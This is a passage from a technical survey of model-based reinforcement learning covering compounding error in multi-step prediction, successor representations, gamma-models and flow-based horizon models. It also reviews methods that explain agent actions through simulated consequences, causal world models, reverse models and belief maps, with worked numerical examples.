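In the example, the probability of being at the start lies between 14 and 80 per cent, and the probability of being 4 or more units away lies between 0 and 66 per cent. Each range contains the true value but is too wide to be very useful. The ranges can narrow only if more rollouts reach step $h$, which usually requires more data from the unfamiliar states.

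Some safety methods use the upper end of such a range. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht and colleagues describe Dyna-SAuR, which trains a filter to replace dangerous actions and counts both crashes and entering an uncertain region as failures. They report that it reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures. Overstating the risk makes sense for a filter that must prevent accidents, but using the upper end in the example would give a 66 per cent chance of being 4 or more units away after 16 steps, when the true chance is 45 per cent.

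## Predicting a distant step without the steps between

A stopping rule limits compounding error by ending the forecast early. Another way to avoid the error is to train a model to predict the state $h$ steps ahead directly. Each training example pairs a recorded state with the state recorded $h$ steps later. For a ten-step forecast of the taxi, we would pair its position and fuel level at one step with those ten steps later. The model never receives its own predictions as input, so their errors can't compound.

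The state $h$ steps ahead depends on what the agent does in the meantime. A one-step model needs only the current action, because the policy can choose the next action from the predicted state. A model that predicts the state $h$ steps ahead directly must either receive the agent's behaviour over all $h$ steps as input or learn to predict for one particular policy.

### An action sequence as input

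Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, train a separate function for each number of steps up to a maximum $H$. Each function takes the present state and a sequence of actions:

$$\hat s_{t+h} = \hat T_h(s_t, a_t, \dots, a_{t+h-1}).$$

To simulate a policy, the agent predicts the next state with $\hat T_1$, and the policy chooses a second action in that predicted state. The agent then gives $\hat T_2$ the original state and both actions, and so on. It uses the intermediate predictions only to choose actions, so a wrong prediction can lead to a wrong action, but each model still predicts from the true original state.

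Asadi and colleagues bound the error in the value of a policy over $H$ steps. For a one-step model, the bound gives the error at step $h$ a weight of $H-h$, because that error affects all later steps. For the multi-step model, each $h$-step error counts only once. With $H = 8$, the weights add up to 28 for the one-step model and 7 for the multi-step model. But if the $h$-step error is $h$ times the one-step error, the multi-step bound is also $1 + 2 + \dots + 7 = 28$ times the one-step error, so the multi-step model loses its advantage. The proof assumes that the policy acts the same way in the predicted states as in the true ones.

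The multi-step model therefore has a better bound only if its error grows more slowly than the number of steps. Asadi and colleagues argue that it does, but they treat the training error as equal for all horizons. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* points out that dynamics over several steps can be much more complex than over one, which can make the direct prediction worse. The doubling map is an extreme example. Its graph has two straight pieces for one step and 1,024 for ten, so a direct ten-step model has far more to learn.

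Asadi and colleagues trained a value function on rollouts of up to eight steps in three simulated control tasks. The multi-step model consistently matched or outperformed the one-step model. It took $H$ times as much computation to train, but the total running time less than doubled.

They also combined short and long predictions. An eight-step forecast can consist of one eight-step prediction, two four-step predictions, or any other sequence of prediction lengths that adds up to eight, which gives 128 possibilities. On one task, averaging several of these forecasts was more accurate than either the direct prediction or the one-step rollout.

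Random environments are harder to predict. In a grid world with a randomly moving ghost, a deterministic model predicted the average of the ghost's possible moves, which was no movement. Asadi and colleagues therefore trained several functions for each horizon, each with its own probability, and this version predicted two steps ahead almost perfectly.

Recorded actions can also carry information about random events that the agent reacted to. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 10 per cent of the time, and the recorded driver brakes for 95 per cent of these pedestrians and never brakes when the road is clear. Among the recorded sequences without braking, only 0.6 per cent include a pedestrian. A direct model trained on these data therefore makes a plan without braking look safe, although a pedestrian would still step out 10 per cent of the time. A one-step model predicts this probability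 correctly, because the pedestrian appears before the driver reacts. The ghost experiment avoided the problem by using data from a random policy.

### A time index and a controller as input

An action sequence gets longer with the horizon, and each horizon needs its own function. Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sequence with the parameters $\theta_\pi$ of the controller that chooses the actions, and make the number of steps an input:

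$$\hat s_{t+h} = f(s_t, h, \theta_\pi).$$

For the cart-pole, $\theta_\pi$ is four numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to each of the four state variables. One network makes predictions for every horizon.

Any two states from the same trajectory can serve as a training example. A trajectory of 200 steps contains 200 one-step transitions but about 20,000 pairs of states. However, these pairs overlap heavily. For example, about 100 pairs are 100 steps apart, but at most two of those cover separate stretches of time. All the pairs from one trajectory also come from the same controller, so 100 trajectories show the effects of at most 100 controllers.

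Lambert and colleagues tested this trajectory-based model on a cart-pole, a robot arm and a quadrotor. It was less accurate than one-step models for the first 25 steps, but at long horizons its squared error was up to ten times lower, even though the one-step models had the advantage of receiving the recorded actions. The tests on a real quadrotor are weaker evidence because they reused the flights from training, all of which had the same controller.

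The next table shows the mean squared error when the models predicted the total reward of a trial, scaled by the trial's length.

| Prediction method | Cart-pole | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-based model | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| One-step model, recorded actions | 0.057 | 0.485 |
| One-step model, actions chosen in predicted states | 0.979 | 0.072 |
| Network that predicts only the total reward | 0.446 | 0.074 |

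The network that predicted only the total reward did much worse than the trajectory-based model. Lee and colleagues recommend predicting the outcome instead of the steps that lead to it, but here the intermediate states were useful for training because each trial provides hundreds of them and only one total reward.

The agent performed best when it used a one-step model and replanned at every step, even though the trajectory-based model made more accurate long-range predictions. The trajectory-based model did better than the one-step model only when the agent planned once, at the start of a trial. Frequent replanning doesn't suit the trajectory-based model, because its training data must come from stretches in which the controller stays the same. The method also works best for controllers with few parameters, because each parameter is an input to the model and a policy network may have thousands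 of weights.

A version of the model that outputs a mean and variance can forecast the spread of states at any step without a rollout. But it forecasts each step separately, so it doesn't show how the steps are related. The machine that a mechanic repairs with probability 0.3 works 75 per cent of the time in the long run. The probability that it works for ten steps in a row is then $0.75 \times 0.9^9$, or 29 per cent, because a working machine has a 0.9 probability of still working at the next step. If we had only the separate forecasts, we might multiply them together and get $0.75^{10}$, or 6 per cent. With a good one-step model, we could estimate the probability by counting the rollouts in which the machine works at all ten steps.

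### When the one-step model is more accurate

*Learning with Imperfect Models* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares rollouts with direct prediction in linear systems. It finds that, given enough data, rolling out a one-step model is more accurate than direct prediction if the model class can represent the system correctly. A direct predictor has to learn separate parameters for each horizon, and its training targets contain the noise of all the steps in between.

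For a system with one variable, the formulas in Somalwar and colleagues' extended analysis reduce to a simple comparison. Let $s_{t+1} = a s_t$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and fit both predictors to $N$ recorded steps. Their expected squared errors at step $h$ exceed that of the best possible forecast by about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,h^2 a^{2h-2} \;\text{ (rollout)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\sum_{m=0}^{h-1}(2m+1)\,a^{2m} \;\text{ (direct)}.$$

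With $a = 0.9$, the factor after $\sigma^2/N$ is 15 for the rollout and 31 for the direct predictor at step 10, and 0.08 and 50 at step 50. The rollout does so well at step 50 because it raises its estimate of $a$ to the 50th power, which correctly gives a result close to zero even if the estimate is slightly off. The direct predictor has to learn from noisy data that the present state has almost no effect by then. As $a$ approaches 1, the difference between the methods disappears.

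The order reverses when the model receives only the latest measurement and that measurement is noisy or leaves out some variables. The rollout's error then doesn't vanish even with unlimited data.

Suppose each measurement in the same system adds independent noise with variance $V/10$, where $V$ is the long-run variance of the state. As before, the noise makes the one-step model underestimate how much of the present state persists, whereas a direct predictor learns the best linear forecast for each horizon. With 1,000 recorded steps, the errors at step 10 exceed those of the best linear forecast by the following amounts.

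| | Rollout | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measurements | 0.003$V$ | 0.006$V$ |
| Noisy measurements | 0.04$V$ | 0.006$V$ |

With noisy measurements and more than roughly 150 recorded steps, the direct predictor has the lower error. But random disturbances after the forecast add an error of about $0.9V$ in every case, so the choice of method makes little difference in this system.

Missing information can matter more for control. When Somalwar and colleagues simulated one system with partial measurements, only a controller based on direct predictions could stabilise it. In a nonlinear system, they again found that rollouts were more accurate when the model received the full state and direct predictions were more accurate when it didn't. In both settings, a one-step model trained with a multi-step loss came between the two.

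Somalwar and colleagues' comparison excludes one-step models that receive several past measurements. Such models can often estimate what a single measurement leaves out, so these results don't show that a system with hidden variables always requires direct prediction.

### The successor representation

Direct models can also learn from single transitions instead of pairs of distant states. The idea goes back to the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For a fixed policy, it is a table whose entry $M(s, x)$ gives the expected number of future visits to state $x$ from state $s$, with a visit $h$ steps ahead counted as $\gamma^{h-1}$. After observing a transition from $s$ to $s'$, the agent updates every entry in the row for $s$:

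$$M(s,x) \leftarrow M(s,x) + \alpha\big[\mathbb{1}(s'=x) + \gamma M(s',x) - M(s,x)\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(s'=x)$ is 1 if the next state is $x$ and 0 otherwise. The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far the entry moves towards its new target. The update bootstraps, because the target contains another entry of the same table.

Suppose a machine goes from new to worn to broken, one stage per step, and then stays broken. We set $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$ and start with a table of zeros. In each pass, we update the rows for new, worn and broken in that order.

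| Pass | New → worn | New → broken | Worn → broken | Broken → broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

No recorded transition leads from new to broken, but the table still learns that a new machine will break, because updates copy information from the row for worn into the row for new. The remaining error halves with each pass. With $\gamma = 0.99$, halving it would take 69 passes.

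The table also separates the dynamics from the rewards. If each step in the broken state gives a reward of $-10$, the value of a new machine is $1 \times (-10) = -10$. If the reward changes to $-20$, we can calculate the new value without relearning anything.

### Gamma-models

A table can't cover continuous states. Janner, Mordatch and Levine (2020), in *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction*, replace it with a neural network that generates possible future states. They call it a gamma-model. Multiplying the successor representation by $1-\gamma$ turns the visit counts into probabilities:

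$$\mu(x \mid s, a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{h-1}\,p_h(x).$$

The model predicts the distribution of the state at the random future time when the process stops. The process stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, so it runs for $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

For each recorded transition, the training target is the real next state with probability $1-\gamma$. Otherwise, it is a sample from the model, starting from that next state and the policy's action there. Because the target uses the policy's action at the next state instead of the recorded one, data from one policy can train a model of another. But each gamma-model describes only one policy, so changing the policy requires more training.

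Once trained, the model needs only one pass to draw a future state. A one-step model would need 299-step rollouts to cover 95 per cent of the same distribution when $\gamma = 0.99$. We can also apply a gamma-model repeatedly and weight the results to reach a longer horizon. A model with $\gamma = 0.9$ needs 29 applications to cover the same 95 per cent, according to Janner and colleagues' formula.

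The gamma-model avoids long rollouts, but errors can accumulate during training instead. Suppose each round of training brings the model to within a total variation distance $\delta$ of its target. The target contains the model's previous error multiplied by at most $\gamma$, so once the error $e$ has settled,

$$e \le \delta + \gamma e, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad e \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

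For a one-step model with error $\varepsilon$, the additive bound $h\varepsilon$ averages to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over the same random times. With $\gamma = 0.99$, both bounds are 100 times the original error. The gamma-model can still be more accurate in practice, but bootstrapping gives it no advantage in this worst case. Janner and colleagues conclude that their method can shift compounding error between training and use but can't eliminate it.

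Their experiments support the method mainly at short horizons. On two simple simulated systems, the predicted distributions looked similar to the true ones for discounts up to 0.95. In control tasks, an agent that combined a gamma-model with a value function learned about twice as fast as SAC, but the gamma-model used a discount of 0.8, so it predicted only five steps ahead on average.

### Longer horizons with flow matching

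Later papers call these models geometric horizon models. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier versions had difficulty making accurate predictions beyond 20 to 50 steps. The paper's method, TD-Flow, uses flow matching, in which a network learns a velocity for every point in space. Random starting points gradually move along these velocities until they follow the desired distribution.

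One straightforward way to combine this with bootstrapping is to draw a finished sample from the old model and train the new model to move towards it from a fresh random point. Because the random points and samples are paired arbitrarily, the paths cross and the network gets conflicting targets at the same place. The most developed version of TD-Flow instead follows the old model's path part of the way and uses the old model's velocity there as the new model's target, which makes the training signal less noisy.

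Farebrother and colleagues report that their method predicts accurately at more than five times the horizon of earlier methods, and is more accurate than those methods at every horizon. They attribute the improvement mainly to lower noise in training. The method still depends on bootstrapping. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss term that uses the model's own predictions has 99 per cent of the weight.

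*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) extends TD-Flow by training one model on several timescales and encouraging its predictions for different horizons to agree. It reports that this improves long-horizon predictions.

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) describes a way to avoid bootstrapping for the policy that collected the data, which is to draw a random number of steps and use the state recorded that many steps later as the target. But if a recording lasts 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, 37 per cent of the times drawn from its first state lie beyond the end. Leaving these out would bias the model towards the near future.

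### Losing track of when

Even a perfect gamma-model doesn't show when a state will occur. Suppose a taxi will visit the gas station at most once, and a model with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives the station a probability of 4.8 per cent. This could mean a 48 per cent chance of arriving at the next step ($0.1 \times 0.48 = 0.048$) or certain arrival at step 8 ($0.1 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.048$).

Janner and colleagues argue that decisions don't require knowing when future events will happen, because the value of an action depends only on the discounted sum of rewards. This is true for an agent that maximises that sum, but a passenger who asks why the taxi turned left would want to know whether it will refuel now or in eight steps.

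In principle, one could calculate the probability at each step from gamma-models with many different discounts, but extracting the probability for step 10 would greatly magnify the models' errors. Fixed-horizon temporal difference learning preserves the timing by learning a separate prediction for each number of steps.

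## Explaining an action by simulating its consequences

A passenger who asks why the taxi turned left usually has an alternative in mind, such as driving straight on. Researchers who study explanation call the agent's choice the fact and the alternative the foil. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (2018), van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues proposed answering such questions by simulating both actions and comparing the results.

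In their example, an agent crosses a small grid from the bottom left to the top right. It has to avoid traps and a monster that moves towards it, and it pays a small penalty for entering a forest. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it reaches a wall and then up. The method answers in four steps:

1. Turn the question into a foil policy. The agent has a learned value for each action in each state, and the method adds a bonus to the actions the user asked about, large enough to outweigh the agent's own preference. At a distance $d$ from the current state, the bonus shrinks by a factor of $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$. It is down to 37 per cent at a distance of $\sigma$ and close to zero at $3\sigma$.
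2. Simulate the agent's policy and the foil policy from the current state for a chosen number of steps.
3. Translate the simulated states and actions into terms the user knows. Classifiers recognise situations, such as standing next to the forest, and outcomes, such as falling into a trap. The designer marks each outcome as good or bad.
4. Report what happens under one policy but not under the other.

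As the bonus fades, the foil policy returns to the agent's normal behaviour, so the simulation shows what this agent would do after a different start.

The simulations can run in a learned model. The explanation then depends on that model twice, because the method also uses simulation to work out the bonus that defines the foil policy.

Van der Waa and colleagues ran an online pilot study in which 82 participants saw pairs of example explanations for the grid and chose the one in each pair that better helped them understand the agent. The explanations covered either only the next action or the whole policy, and listed either all the consequences or only the differences from the second-best choice. Participants preferred explanations that addressed the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. The best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have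 seemed trivial.

The pilot measured preferences, not whether the explanations were true or helped anyone predict what the agent would do. If people do want to hear about whole policies, the simulations have to be longer, and longer simulations are harder for a learned model to get right.

### The likeliest path

Van der Waa and colleagues get a single path in a random environment by taking the most likely transition at every step. If each move has its intended result with probability 0.9, the path on which all ten moves succeed has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent. The explanation leaves out the other futures, which together have a probability of 65 per cent.

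This matters most when the agent is trying to avoid a risk. Suppose the agent takes a detour, and the user asks why it didn't take a shortcut that runs past traps for five steps, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping into one at each step. The agent takes the detour because the shortcut ends in a trap 41 per cent of the time. But on the likeliest path the agent never slips, so even with a perfect model, an explanation based on that path shows only that the shortcut reaches the goal sooner, which makes the detour look like a mistake.

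Taking the most likely transition at every step doesn't always give the most likely path. Suppose the first move leads to cell A with probability 0.6 and to cell B with probability 0.4. A leads to four cells with equal probability, while B always leads to the same cell. The method goes through A and produces a path with probability 0.15, but the path through B has probability 0.4.

The comparison in step 4 can lose more information because it treats each path as a set. If both policies lead through the forest, one for a single step and the other for five, the explanation can leave out the forest.

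Van der Waa and colleagues mention constructing a Markov chain of the possible states instead of a single path. If there are too many states, we can sample many rollouts under each policy and count the outcomes. The explanation could then include the 41 per cent risk. But it would also depend on the model's probabilities, whereas the most likely path only requires the model to get the most likely transition right at each step.

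### What model errors do to an explanation

Suppose the taxi again has fuel for ten attempted moves, and its destination is nine cells away. It detours to refuel, and the passenger asks why it didn't drive straight there. Errors in the model can make the answer worse in four ways.

| Damage | If the taxi drove straight on | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | It might run out of fuel | It would hit a roadblock that doesn't exist |
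| Wrong time | The tank would be empty after ten moves | The tank would be empty after eight moves |
| Wrong probability | It would fall short 26% of the time | It would fall short 9% of the time |
| Reversed comparison | It would be more likely to fall short than after refuelling | It would be less likely to fall short than after refuelling |

The model could get the time wrong by overestimating the fuel used per move by a quarter, or the probability wrong by underestimating how often a move fails. Either way, the passenger still learns the right reason for the stop. But if the model predicts the wrong event, the passenger is given a false reason, and if it reverses the comparison, a sensible action looks foolish or a foolish one sensible.

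A comparison can be right even if both forecasts are wrong. If the model overestimates both risks by 5 percentage points, the difference between them is still correct. Errors that differ between the agent's choice and the foil distort the comparison. Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent for the agent's choice and 20 per cent for the foil, and the two estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The model then ranks the risks in the wrong order about 1 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation for the foil is 10 points instead, this rises to about 17 per cent.

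### Why the foil is harder to predict

The error is likely to be larger for the foil, because the agent has usually tried it less often. Suppose the agent has visited a state 10,000 times and taken the foil action on 100 of those visits. If each action carries a 10 per cent risk, the estimated risk has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points for the usual action and 3 percentage points for the foil.

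The gap widens when the foil lasts several steps. If it consists of three actions, each of which the agent takes independently with 1 per cent probability, the whole sequence occurs about once in a million attempts. A one-step model doesn't need the whole sequence in its training data, but it does need data from the states the sequence leads to, which the agent may never have visited.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in MuZero, which has reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. MuZero plans by searching through possible action sequences in a learned model. The researchers trained 80 MuZero agents on three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. For sampled states, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the true rewards for every possible sequence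 of eight actions in the pole-balancing task and four actions in the other two.

The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This held on all three tasks throughout training, and seemed to become more pronounced over time. The error also grew with the horizon, even for the agent's own policy.

MuZero's planning partly avoids the problem, because a learned policy steers the search towards actions the agent is already likely to take, where the model is more accurate. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and also replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with simulated rollouts, planning failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. An explanation can't be limited to these likely actions, because the user chooses the foil (the alternative action to compare).

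Not every foil is rare. The agent may have tried its second-best action often, especially early in training. If trying a foil is safe, one could also collect more data on it before using it in an explanation.

### Predicting a Sokoban player's next moves

Part of making an agent explainable is helping people predict what it will do, according to *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022). *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tests how well a neural network can predict an agent's behavior from different kinds of information about the agent.

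They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Chung and colleagues trained four kinds of agent:

- MuZero, which plans with a learned model by a fixed search procedure.
- Thinker, which learns for itself how to use a model for planning.
- DRC, a recurrent network that has no model but behaves in some ways as if it plans.
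- IMPALA, a model-free agent that doesn't plan.

A separate network, the predictor, had to forecast the agent's next five actions, and its answer counted as correct only if all five were right. It also had to predict whether the agent would step within five steps on a randomly chosen blue tile, which had no effect on the game.

For MuZero and Thinker, the predictor received the agent's internal plans. For DRC and IMPALA, it received either the activity of the agent's network or a five-step rollout of the agent's policy in a learned model. In a baseline test, it received only the current state and action.

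With 50,000 training examples, MuZero's plans raised the accuracy of predicting all five actions correctly from 40 to 87 per cent. If the five predictions were equally accurate and independent, accuracy for each action would have risen from 83 to 97 per cent. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The network activity of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved predictions of actions but not predictions about the blue tile, probably because these agents had no reason to track it.

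The rollouts for DRC and IMPALA gave even better results than the plans of MuZero and Thinker, for actions and for the blue tile. The learned model was very close to the real game, so the agents behaved almost the same in both. These results are evidence against Ruggeri and colleagues' view that rollouts are too unreliable for explanations, at least for five-step rollouts in a deterministic game.

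Chung and colleagues then made the environment harder to model in two ways and, in a third test, made the model smaller. They show how the predicted images went wrong when the player moved up five times.

| Change | Error in the predicted images |
|---|---|
| Much smaller model | A box passes through a wall, and the blue tile disappears |
| A quarter of the agent's actions randomly have no effect | The player gradually fades |
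| The game shows the player up to one step from its true position | The player disappears |

The box in the wall is the kind of false event that would ruin an explanation. We would expect the fading from a deterministic model that averages over the player's possible positions. Because a quarter of the actions fail, all five moves succeed only 24 per cent of the time.

Under these conditions, action predictions generally lost more accuracy with rollouts than with internal plans. Chung and colleagues suggest that a policy acting in a poor model encounters states unlike those it saw in training, and so behaves differently than it would in reality. A plan comes from the agent's own decision process, so it can still show what the agent will do next when the agent's predictions about the future are wrong. For predictions about the blue tile, plans were better in some cases and rollouts in others.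 Predicting the agent's actions is of limited help if the model doesn't show their consequences.

Plans and rollouts came from different agents, so the comparison doesn't show which would work better for the same agent. Chung and colleagues also trained only one agent of each kind for each of the three changes. The predictor could learn to correct consistent errors in a rollout, whereas a person reading the rollout as an explanation would have to accept it as it is.

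### Models that predict values but not states

In the Sokoban study, MuZero used a model trained to predict images of the game, unlike the original MuZero. In the original, one network turns the current observation into an internal state, a second predicts the next internal state and the reward for a given action, and a third estimates the value of an internal state and the probability of each action. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities with targets from recorded games and from MuZero's own search, but it never compares an internal state with a real one.

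This can be enough for choosing actions, because a planner that maximises expected reward only needs to predict how much reward each action sequence will bring. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects MuZero to models that only need to assign policies their correct values. Under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a measure of the model's value error for the policy that collected the data.

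Suppose one action always leads to a reward of 5, and another leads to 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 5, so a model that predicts 5 for both is good enough for planning. But a user can't use this model to find out why the agent took a gamble, because it doesn't represent the two possible outcomes. It can also treat two streets as the same state if a taxi earns the same reward on both.

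In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on the board games Go and Gomoku and on three Atari games. They trained it together with a decoder, a network that turns MuZero's internal state back into an image. The decoder had no large overall effect on playing strength.

In the board games, the decoded images stayed accurate for a few simulated steps and were blurry after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts became blurred or disappeared. Training covered only five simulated steps, and the Atari images became much worse beyond that. However, the Breakout image lacked the ball even before any simulated step. A ball covers few pixels, so the decoder may leave it out even if the internal state contains its position. An object missing from the image doesn't prove the model has lost track of it.

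The search can also contain impossible states. In Gomoku, the first player to get five stones in a row wins. Guei and colleagues show a search tree in which one branch places a stone on an occupied point, and another continues after Black has won until White also has five in a row. The predicted value still correctly favoured Black. On average, the values remained accurate for about ten simulated steps after the end of a game. A good decision can therefore be based on a simulated future that would make no sense to a user.

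Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's strength partly to the way its search averages the values of many simulated states. In Go, some values were too high and others too low, so the average was more accurate than a single value. In Pong, averaging made no difference, but the errors stayed within a limited range. Averaging doesn't remove all the harm, as the agents for Breakout and Ms. Pacman played worse when the search grew to thousands of simulations. Averaging also doesn't help an explanation that shows the user a single simulated future.

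Adding a loss for predicted images, as in the Sokoban study, makes the model easier to interpret. The designers then have to decide which details the model should preserve, including details that don't affect the reward but may matter to a user.

### Causal chains

A rollout can also be too detailed, since it shows every variable at every step but not which changes led to the reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) addresses this with a model that learns which variables affect which.

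One method describes the state with a few named variables. For each variable, it uses statistical tests to find which current variables and actions influence its next value, then trains a network to predict that value from only those variables and actions. To explain an action, it simulates the most likely trajectory and keeps only the chains of influence that lead from the starting state to a reward.

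In one example, an agent plays a small game based on StarCraft II and earns a reward for every marine (a soldier) it produces. The agent decided to build supply depots. In the simulation, the number of depots rose from 7 to 11 immediately, barracks from 1 to 6 within three steps, and marines from 0 to 6 after four steps. A shorter version of the explanation mentions only the marines and the reward. To compare the decision with a foil, or alternative action, the method replaces the first action, simulates again and reports the differences.

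In a test environment with misleading correlations, the method identified 99.3 per cent of the causal dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0 per cent for a version without the statistical tests. These scores measure how well the model identifies which variables matter, not how accurately it predicts their values after four steps. The chains still come from a rollout, so errors can compound, and here too the most likely trajectory leaves out most possible futures.

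The StarCraft example also shows how a lack of data can distort the answer to a question about a foil. Workers collect minerals, so more workers bring in more money, but the learned model contained no link from the number of workers to money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent not having explored enough how more workers would affect the game. If a user asked why the agent didn't build more workers, the model would predict their cost but not the extra income, so the explanation would make the agent's decision look better than it was.

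The same answer might still correctly describe why the agent made its decision. Yu and colleagues used this model to train the policy, so the agent may have built few workers partly because the model predicted no benefit from building more. They argue that explanations are more faithful when they come from the model used in training. This is a good reason to show users the model's predictions, including the wrong ones, as long as users know that these are the agent's expectations and may be false. If a model played no part in training or planning, we can't use its errors to explain the agent's decisions.

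### Simulating backwards

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) avoids distant predictions. If the user expected another action, its method describes what the environment would have had to look like for the agent to choose it.

One method adds a reverse world model to DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy in a learned model. The ordinary model first predicts the state that the expected action would lead to. The reverse model then uses this state and the action to generate an image of the state before it. It learns from the agent's recorded experience in reverse order, so it tends to generate situations in which the agent took that action during training. Errors have little chance to compound because the method predicts only one step forward and one step back.

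Singh and colleagues tested the method in an online study with 70 participants. The researchers trained agents to make coffee in a virtual kitchen with strange ingredients such as lava, then changed the kitchen so that the agents failed. Participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 of the participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent had expected. To identify the cause, participants had to choose the right object and the right description of what had happened to it. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being correct.

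| Change to the kitchen | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The differences were statistically significant for each change. Participants who saw the generated images were also more satisfied, trusted the system more and reported a lower mental workload. They took about as long as the others. The added trust may not be desirable, since the agents had failed in every scenario.

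The test suited the method. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, so a good image of what the agent expected would show the original kitchen, and participants could compare it with the altered one. An agent trained in many kitchens might choose the expected action in several different situations, and one image couldn't show them all. The study also compared showing the generated images only with giving no explanation, and didn't test them against a simulation of the future.

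The reverse model needs data about the foil too. It learns from the same experience as the agent, and Singh and colleagues warn that it may need additional exploration to predict states far from the agent's usual path well. The model also doesn't fully answer the passenger's original question. A generated image could show that the taxi would have driven straight on with a fuller tank, but not how likely the taxi was to run out of fuel on the way, or when.

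## Explaining an action by learning its expected outcomes directly

The value an agent learns for each action takes future rewards into account, but Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that the agent's expectations about the future can't be recovered from a value alone. In their example, one action leads from the start to an upper state and the other leads to a lower state. In either state, the better of two final actions earns 2 points and the other earns 1. Both first actions are therefore worth 2, so a value of 2 for the start doesn't show which state the agent expects to reach.

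Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training can produce explanations of this kind, but their proof covers only methods that work from the values. Someone who also has the policy and a simulator can run the agent and see which way it goes. That still doesn't show which future states the agent's value estimates came from, which is what Yau and colleagues want to know.

### Belief maps

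Their solution is to record the expected future while the agent learns. For each state and action, a table called a belief map holds the expected discounted number of visits to every state-action pair. Whenever the agent updates a value, it also updates the map:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big[\mathbb{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_{s,a}$ is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in the next state $s'$. The map is related to the successor representation, but it is updated on the same transitions as the agent's values, in the same order and with the same learning rate $\alpha$.

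If the reward depends only on the state and action, multiplying the expected visits by the rewards gives the agent's value:

$$\sum_{x,b} H(s,a)[x,b]\; R(x,b) = Q(s,a).$$

The identity holds at the start because both tables are zero. Each update takes the same weighted average in both tables, with a reward in one and a visit in the other, so it preserves the identity.

The learned values and the belief map agree even when both tables are wrong. Suppose a taxi trip consists of a drive that earns nothing and a drop-off that earns 20, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no discounting. After one pass, updating the drop-off first, the drop-off has a value of 10 and the drive a value of 5. The belief map for the drive contains 0.25 expected drop-offs, and $0.25 \times 20 = 5$. The true figures for the drive are one drop-off and a value of 20, but the map correctly reflects what the agent has learned so far.

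The identity is also a weak check on a map of unknown origin, because any state with zero reward drops out of the sum, so its entry could take any value. With neural networks, the identity no longer holds exactly, because the two networks start from random weights. Yau and colleagues warn that a map could then attribute the wrong intention to an agent.

They demonstrate the method on a simplified game of blackjack, in which the player draws cards to get as close to 21 as possible without going over. When the player has 10 and the dealer shows a 7, the belief map for drawing a card peaks at 20. Four of the thirteen ranks count as ten, so the next card has a 31 per cent chance of bringing the total to 20. The map also shows that the agent's policy is to keep drawing until it has a high total.

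Yau and colleagues then trained a second agent on a small, fixed set of recorded games. It played worse and stopped drawing cards early because it overestimated the chance of going over 21, as its belief map showed.

### True to the agent or true to the world

The second agent's map explains well why the agent stops early, but it poorly predicts what would happen if the agent drew a card. An explanation is faithful to the agent if it correctly describes what the agent learned to expect, and faithful to the world if it correctly describes what will happen. If the agent has learned well, its expectations match what will happen, so the same explanation is faithful to both.

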